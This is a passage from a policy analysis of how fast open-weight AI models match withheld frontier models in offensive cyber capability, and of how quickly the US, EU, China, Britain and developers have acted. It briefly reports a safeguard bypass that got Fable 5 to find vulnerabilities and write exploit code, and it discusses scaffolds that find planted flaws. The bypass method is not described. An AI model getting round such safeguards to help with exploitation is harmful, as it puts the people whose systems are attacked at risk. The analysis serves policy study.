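Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, that withholding a model overlooks the scaffold, because offensive capability belongs to the two together. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a small program and gave the program to an open-weight model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The model found all nine when it ran within a system that included conventional security tools and material written by hand. Without those parts, it pointed to the right line of code for two and could not trigger any.

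In a project called AgentFlow, an open-weight model with an automatically improved scaffold reportedly found ten unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser. If attackers can do the same, a better scaffold could end defenders' preparation time without any new model. Axios reports that the security firm Aisle says its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests, though Aisle has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells that system.

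The small experiment is weak evidence about real software. Riegler and colleagues had repeatedly revised their system against the same nine flaws on which it scored perfectly, and they acknowledge that it may not do as well on other programs. They also didn't test a larger model, so they don't know how much a better one would have helped. AISI's results on Zero Energy, where only the newer models succeeded, suggest that the choice of model can still be decisive.

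Riegler and colleagues call restriction necessary but not sufficient. They accept that it gives defenders time against specific attacks on specific products, but think it does less to slow the general spread of offensive skill. Their best evidence is GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks within weeks of Mythos Preview's 68.6%. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, so its release gave attackers less freedom than published weights would have.

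A developer can still give defenders time by withholding a model, but it can't tell them exactly how long they have. Attackers may improve their scaffolds without announcing it, so defenders who don't hurry until an open-weight model matches the withheld one may already be late.

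## What governments and developers have done, and how long it took

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable models for security work. The US government began to intervene in June, and within five weeks it had issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline, persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model, and lifted both restrictions. Laws and international agreements have taken far longer.

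### Before and after publication

Preventive measures, such as a required safety test or an order to keep the weights private, must take effect before a model's weights are published. Security standards, policing and chip controls can start at any time. Chip controls can slow a developer's next model by limiting its computing power, but they do little about models that people are already running.

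The main US measure of 2026, the White House's 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, combines both approaches. It gave agencies 30 days to make government computers more secure and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures are useful whether or not a model's weights are public, and only the order's section on releasing frontier models is preventive.

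### The executive order on early access

Mythos Preview prompted the order, but the White House nearly abandoned it. Officials cancelled a signing planned for 21 May about three hours beforehand, when some of the company leaders due to attend were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and let China take the lead. The president signed a revised order twelve days later. According to Tech Policy Press, the May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, which the final version cut to 30.

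Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government helps choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. Each step is voluntary, and the order says that the section setting out this process cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

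Agencies finished the framework in early August, about 17 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The president signed the order eight weeks after the announcement, and the agencies took another nine weeks to carry it out. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks late.

A shorter review is easier to staff because officials have fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window and two with a 30-day window. But defenders in Landolt and colleagues' simulations needed 12 to 24 weeks, much longer than 30 days.

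A president can issue an executive order quickly, partly because it needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. According to PPC Land, the new framework resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He signed the voluntary framework more than 16 months later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

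On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to only a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both versions off for everyone, which was more than the order required.

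According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 26 June the department let certain US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

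During those 19 days Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic disputes that the withdrawal was necessary. It says every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including some of its own older models and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If so, the government removed a product used around the world over something people could still do with a model nobody could withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a technique which got past the safeguards once would work on more dangerous requests, and they could hardly have ruled that out in three days.

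The government's legal authority was also in doubt. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the order, a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

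### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public in June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. CAISI tested it further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

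Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government was worried about. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives consider it risky to skip the voluntary tests, particularly if someone later finds a safety problem. OpenAI cooperated, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

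The government's role kept growing. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July officials were choosing which companies could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through Glasswing and Daybreak. In December Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that this followed accounts of the NSA pressing AI companies to curb such research.

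### What critics say restriction costs

Several critics think the US now has a licensing system that no law established. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created involuntary preapproval in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the government had not hired the experts it needed.

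A mandatory system would need a basis in statute, which the order doesn't claim to have. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without that basis. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no formal decision for a judge to review. The administration has also kept the August framework secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

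Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, gives the hypothetical example of a president who lets only one political party use a powerful new model before an election. A president could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

Most of these critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Conner's article proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law. Seventeen days before the Fable 5 order, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of orderly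 review were likely to get something worse, because a government without a process would improvise one under pressure after an attack.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning or any contractual remedy. When some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, Glasswing's international partners still had to wait. The European Commission had confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos on 1 June, and within two weeks it learned that Washington could override such arrangements for newer models.

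Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The last recommendation complicates efforts to limit the number of uncontrollable models. Each time Washington cuts off a closed model, foreign users have more reason to prefer one that no government can take away. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that the restrictions could slow US companies and help their Chinese rivals sell models.

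### The exemption for open-weight models

The August framework calls for testing only closed US models with leading cyber capabilities, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. The headline of クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) describes the exemption as a strange place to draw the line.

It is strange because testing before release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can correct for all users afterwards.

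One argument for the exemption is that the strongest open-weight models on cyber tests are Chinese. A rule for US companies would not cover them, and it would give customers a reason to choose GLM or Kimi over an American model. The administration also wanted to avoid slowing innovation. But if a US company did produce a frontier open-weight model, the exemption would let the company release it without showing it to anyone first.

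Later in August, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A US law could bind American developers and stop American companies from hosting or renting out a Chinese model, but it couldn't prevent a Chinese company from publishing one on a server in China.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

The United States has more influence over Chinese developers through the chips they use to train models. It has required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies since 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also covered those companies' subsidiaries abroad.

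But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that someone else owned outside China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap, by 369 votes to 22, but the bill was still pending in June. The department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, three years after the original requirement. In January 2026, however, the department had made it easier to sell China certain advanced chips, by reviewing applications one at a time instead of presuming it would refuse them.

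Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

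A longer interval between Moonshot's releases would matter even if its new models were no further behind closed models than before. If each model were five months behind at release, it would be 11 months behind by the time Moonshot replaced it with six months between releases, and 17 months behind with 12 months between them. Attackers would have to wait longer for each improvement, unless Z.ai, DeepSeek or another developer filled the gap.

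Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the effect could be a lag of up to nine months behind competitors. If nine months is the total lag, it is two to five months longer than the four to seven months AISI measured.

The chip rule's effect will be hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been blocking attempts to train models on their outputs, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both the rule and this blocking. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, then moved its target to the end of the year, and sources now say the rule could push it into 2027. Since the rule took effect only on 19 November, it probably doesn't explain the whole delay. AI developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, and may prefer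 to blame US restrictions when they do.

The rule came too late for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published earlier that month.

### Laws in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers, including foreign ones, that offer powerful general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not the models are open-weight. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that level. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

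The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before such models were a main concern, and negotiators added most of these duties after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties began to apply 32 months after that release, and the Commission could issue fines after 44 months.

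The Act does not require developers to get approval before they publish weights. The Commission can fine a company or require it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but withdrawal can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A fine could still influence a developer's next decision, though it would matter more to a company with many European customers than to one that only puts files online. A developer could also exclude EU users in its licence and publish the weights anyway.

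China was quicker. Its regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion.

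These are real checks before release, but they apply to services for the public in China and were designed mainly to control what a chatbot tells its users. Someone in Brazil who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it privately is not using such a service. The measures therefore give the authorities some control over Z.ai's chatbot but do not clearly require the company to test a model for offensive cyber capability before publishing its weights. Chinese officials could probably still block publication, because they also have informal ways to stop a domestic company.

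### Britain's international plan

Britain tests frontier models more thoroughly than most governments but has no law that lets it stop a release. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a bill on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first.

On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

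Because China belongs to the G20, the plan could in theory reach the developers that British and American laws can't. But principles don't bind a company until its own government enforces them. If the G20 agreed on the compact in mid-2027 and China passed a law within four months, as it did in 2023, the law would take effect nearly a year after Burnham's announcement. Even on these optimistic assumptions, that is longer than the lag AISI measured.

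### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, the clearest case of a developer delaying an open-weight model on its own initiative. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world needs "an open shield". Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

A delay of this kind needs no legislation and can begin the day a company finds a problem, but its length depends on the company's judgement. The two-week delay was about half the review period that the US framework offers for closed models, and no outside body had to agree that the model was ready. When Anthropic tested the model in September, it still found the model's safeguards weak.

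### How these times compare with the lag

The measures took anywhere from a few days to more than three years.

| Measure | What prompted it | In effect | Time taken | Binds Chinese open-weight developers? | Any use once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework for early testing | Mythos Preview | Early August 2026 | 4 months | No | No |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way past Fable 5's safeguards | 12 June 2026 | 3 days after release | No | No |
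| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | US government request | 26 June 2026 | Within about a month of previews | No | No |
| US rule on overseas data centres | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | 19 November 2026 | 3 years after the chip licence rule | Indirectly | Can delay later models |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Rise of general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 32 and 44 months after ChatGPT | Yes, if offered in the EU | Can penalise, but not recall |
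| China's generative AI measures | Rise of public chatbots | August 2023 | 4 months from draft | Yes, for public services in China | Only for those services |
| Manchester Compact | Fear of losing control of AI | Planned for 2027 | Not yet agreed | Only if China enforces it | Depends on the final text |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 | The model's cyber capability | August 2026 | Immediate, for 2 weeks | Z.ai only, by choice | No |

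AISI's lag of four to seven months is longer than the US took to issue its emergency order and close to the time it took to finish the testing framework. Officials finished the framework shortly before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come near Mythos Preview in exploit tests. The framework would have been ready just in time if it had been mandatory and had covered Z.ai.

The European duties took four to eight times as long as the lag. A law that takes this long can't be written in response to a particular model, so it has to cover models that don't exist yet. This is one reason to base duties on a general measure such as training computation, or to let regulators update the threshold, instead of naming a capability that will be commonplace by the time the law applies.

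Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power to do so. The Commerce Department acted within three days of Fable 5's release because Congress had passed the export-control law in 2018. The EU now has its law as well, so its next action could be much faster than its first. A country without a suitable law would still need time to pass one before it could act.

### Speed and reach

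The June events could be read as showing that governance can be fast. The US government restricted two frontier models before most organisations had decided whether to use them, and it arranged a limited release of GPT-5.6 just by asking. On this view, the argument's fifth premise, that preventive measures take longer than the lag allows, is too pessimistic because it is based on the pace of ordinary legislation.

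The other reading is that the government acted quickly only where it least needed to. Anthropic and OpenAI could already correct their models after release, and the order worked because Anthropic could switch off every copy its customers used. If the department had sent the same letter to Z.ai after August, Z.ai could have closed its service, but the downloaded copies would have kept working. US export rules also generally exclude published software and technology.

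The evidence for 2026 fits the second reading better. None of the fast measures stopped or delayed an open-weight model. Z.ai itself imposed the only delay that applied to such a model. The chip rule may delay other open-weight models, but it took years.

But the record also suggests that fast action on an open-weight model may be possible. The developers of the three strongest Chinese models of 2026 each left a gap between offering the model and publishing its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, 11 days later. The gap was two weeks for GLM-5.3 and was due to be no more than 12 days for K3.1 Pro. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due.

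Testers therefore needed no more than a week, and the Commerce Department needed three days to act on Fable 5. One after the other, those steps would take up to ten days, which would just fit into the shortest of the three gaps. The British and American governments had the test results for K3 in time, but they had no authority over Moonshot. China had that authority, but its published rules didn't clearly call for this kind of check.

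A power to pause publication would also be less drastic than a permanent ban. A developer whose model was paused by mistake could publish it a few weeks later, as Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days, but officials could not reverse a decision to let a dangerous model through. This supports short pauses while testers work, although repeated pauses would become costly for developers and give officials the same opportunities for favouritism that worry critics in the United States.

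No law required Moonshot or Z.ai to leave a gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and a developer that expected a government to intervene could do both on the same day. Governments could rely on this gap only if a rule required developers to leave one, and the rule would have to apply in China.

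## How much time remains

How long governments and developers have left to act depends on which level of capability they want to keep from spreading. For any one level,

time remaining = date the frontier reached the level + lag − today's date

The first two terms give the date when an open-weight model is expected to reach that level, which is the deadline for preventive measures. The results below assume that today is 9 December 2026 and use AISI's lag of four to seven months.

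| Level of capability | Date the frontier reached it | Open-weight equivalent | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights public in November 2026 | None |
| Completing Zero Energy | 3 September 2026 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 | 25 to 115 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, today's frontier | November 2026 | March to June 2027 | About 3 to 7 months |
| Beyond any known model | Unknown | 4 to 7 months after the frontier | Unknown |

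### Levels that closed models have reached

It is too late to keep cyberattack ability at the level of Mythos 5 out of models no one can withdraw. AISI published its comparison with K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about a month after that model's weights became public, so anyone who waited for the result was too late to act before the release.

Time ran out earlier for simpler work. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from late January 2026. On structured security tasks, it was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both less than three months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

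The Zero Energy estimate starts from the release of GPT-6 Astra, the earliest model known to have completed that network. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. On this estimate, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between early January and early April 2027.

The later part of that range looks more likely. K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model AISI has tested, failed on Zero Energy, so someone would have to publish a considerably better model within weeks to meet the January date. Z.ai's next model may slip into 2027, and reports put Moonshot's Kimi K4 in mid-2027. If both are late and no other developer releases a strong enough model first, even April could be too early. But Moonshot took only three months to get from Kimi K3 to the much stronger K3.1 Pro, so January is still possible.

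Part of the lag had passed before the public knew that any model could complete Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. A government that waited for this evidence would have had one to four months left instead of four to seven. Testers could recover some of that time by preparing harder networks before models that can complete them arrive.

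Few of the measures governments have tried could be completed in 25 to 115 days. The US framework for early testing took about 119 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and China's rules on generative AI took effect four months after they were drafted. In 25 to 115 days, a government could issue an order under an existing law, or a developer could decide to delay publication. A government that started now and worked as fast as the US did on its framework might finish before models no one can withdraw reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra.

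### Levels no closed model is known to have reached

For higher levels of cyberattack capability, the time remaining is the time until a closed model reaches them plus the lag before open-weight models catch up. Nobody knows how long a closed model will take to reach them.

Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges test whether models can find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware, at four grades of difficulty. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, "Elite".

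Rising scores on the hard challenges suggest that models are getting closer to solving the Elite ones, but don't show how close they are. The two Elite scores of zero don't show a trend, because a model that almost solves a challenge gets the same score as one that makes no progress. A later model may already have solved an Elite challenge.

The people who build the tests also find it hard to predict when models will reach a level. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). But GPT-6 Astra was on sale three months before AISI announced the results. Models may already have reached some other levels too, because developers can have models in their laboratories that outsiders have never tested.

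Governments can work out which measures could be ready in time even without knowing when the frontier will reach a given level of capability. A measure that takes four months would be just in time for any level not yet reached, even if a closed model reaches it tomorrow and open-weight models follow after four months, AISI's lowest estimate of the lag. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A law that takes that long would be in time only if the frontier needs another 25 to 28 months to reach the level.

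If the cyber time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be 40 to 60 times longer by then. If it doubles every eight months instead, it will be about 9 to 11 times longer. A task 40 times longer isn't necessarily 40 times more dangerous, so legislators would also have to guess what harm such models could do.

### How well the method would have worked in 2026

AISI measured the lag in July 2026, so comparing it with later models can show whether it was a good guide. AISI wrote that the result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

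Applying the lag of four to seven months anyway would have given fairly accurate predictions. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April gives a range of 7 August to 7 November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests, in late August. Counting from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June gives a range of 9 October to 9 January, and K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November.

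Kimi K3's failure to produce a full exploit in CAISI's July results is also unsurprising under this method. K3 came out less than four months after Mythos Preview, and AISI's figures imply that an open-weight model would take longer than that to match it. The failure therefore does not by itself show that open-weight developers will struggle to repeat the spring's jumps.

The method missed at least once. Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the method would have predicted an open-weight equivalent by July 2026 at the latest. GLM-5.3 came out in August. With so few cases, and ranges three months wide, this record supports the method only modestly. A planner should allow for a miss of at least a month in either direction.

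Forecasts that assumed the lag would keep shrinking did worse. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.

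Dborin had doubted the straight line from the start. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. A forecast that the lag would stay about the same would have been better.

The same caution applies to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, used METR's data on software tasks to estimate that closed models' time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and open-weight models' every 3.9 months, with closed models ahead by a factor of 1.74. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. That may happen, but the forecast relies on the same assumption that failed in Dborin's case, and the data cover software tasks rather than security.

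General ability is also a poor proxy for security skill here. With a lag of 93 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, an open-weight model would have been able to complete Zero Energy by 5 December, but no such model is publicly known.

### What the security agencies forecast

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They didn't say how many months, or what would count as a transformation. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be publicly available within months.

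On CyberScoop's reading, the agencies were right. GLM-5.3's weights became public about two months after the statement and K3.1 Pro's after less than five.

If the agencies meant that AI would transform attack and defence, the evidence is less clear, and it appeared first on the defenders' side. Three months after the statement, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In October, according to Martin, the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core program. The NCSC did not report its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks until late November.

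The NCSC's own forecast is easier to check because it specifies a capability level and a year. Martin quotes the agency's assessment that today's closed frontier "is likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". If today's frontier is GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's lag gives a date between March and June 2027, which is consistent with the forecast. But any lag from about two months to thirteen would also give a date in 2027. An organisation can therefore expect these models next year, but can't tell from the forecast whether a security project due to finish in September will be ready in time.

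Anthropic's June forecast gave a narrower range for models like Mythos at other companies, between December 2026 and June 2027. Moonshot got there sooner.

Defenders may also gain less from a month of preparation than attackers gain from a month of access. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. Organisations that plan to use AI for defence should therefore allow time to introduce it safely and to fix what it finds.

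### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

All these dates depend on someone publishing the weights of a model as good as the closed one. If the leading open-weight developers stopped doing so, the lag would grow.

Developers have so far kept releasing open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main releases since 2023. Its 2026 entries include GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, all from Chinese companies. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, although by then it was clear how much such models could help attackers.

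Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer has become somewhat more cautious about how it releases models. A company willing to wait two weeks might one day wait six months, or sell access to its best model and publish only an older one. But Z.ai did publish GLM-5.3, so the delay is weaker evidence of a move away from open release.

The Chinese government could change this faster than the companies could. Martin's September article says that the Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about AI and cybersecurity similar to those of Western agencies. If Beijing decided that Chinese open-weight models also endangered Chinese networks, it would have a reason to stop companies from publishing them. But it would also have a reason to allow publication, because free models win Chinese companies users abroad.

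The United States has been moving towards open-weight AI. Mozilla reports that over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, a major US developer resumed publishing its models' weights, and Washington debated banning open weights but decided against it.

By Raschka's figures, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If only the Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, new capabilities would therefore reach open-weight models roughly 84 days later. That could be enough time to get a measure like the US testing framework ready, but the policy would not affect K3.1 Pro.

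### What else could change the dates

Chip limits are the government measure most likely to lengthen the lag. If the new US rule on overseas data centres increased the lag to nine months, the highest figure in press reports, we would expect an open-weight model able to complete Zero Energy in early June 2027 instead of April at the latest. A longer lag would fit with the reported delay of Kimi K4.

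Higher computing needs would also help, because fewer attackers could afford to run the models. But Zero Energy gives little reason to expect them, since its typical run cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

Hardware may be a bigger obstacle than price, but probably not for long. If Epoch AI's one-year lag for models that fit on a consumer graphics card also holds for security, a home computer could run a model like Mythos 5 by about June 2027.

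The remaining time the table gives for any level could drop to zero overnight if someone stole the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra and posted them online. The lag doesn't account for theft because it is based only on when developers chose to publish. Defenders should therefore not count on having even 25 days.

Faster AI research would bring the frontier to each new level sooner, and it would also shorten the lag before open-weight models reached that level, if their developers kept up. With closed models ahead by Mozilla's factor of 1.74, the lag is 4.4 months when the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and 2.4 months when it doubles every three. If research sped up only inside the closed companies, their lead in capability would grow and the lag might not shrink.

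Copying from closed models could help open-weight developers catch up, though probably less in security than in other areas. According to The Decoder, AISI turned off the US models' safeguards for its tests, which revealed skills that the public versions almost never show. Closed developers therefore have another reason to keep their filters strong, because a jailbreak that works at scale would expose those skills to rivals as well as help attackers directly.

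An open-weight model could also reach the Zero Energy level without any new release if someone trained K3.1 Pro further or built a better scaffold for it, and they would not have to tell anyone.
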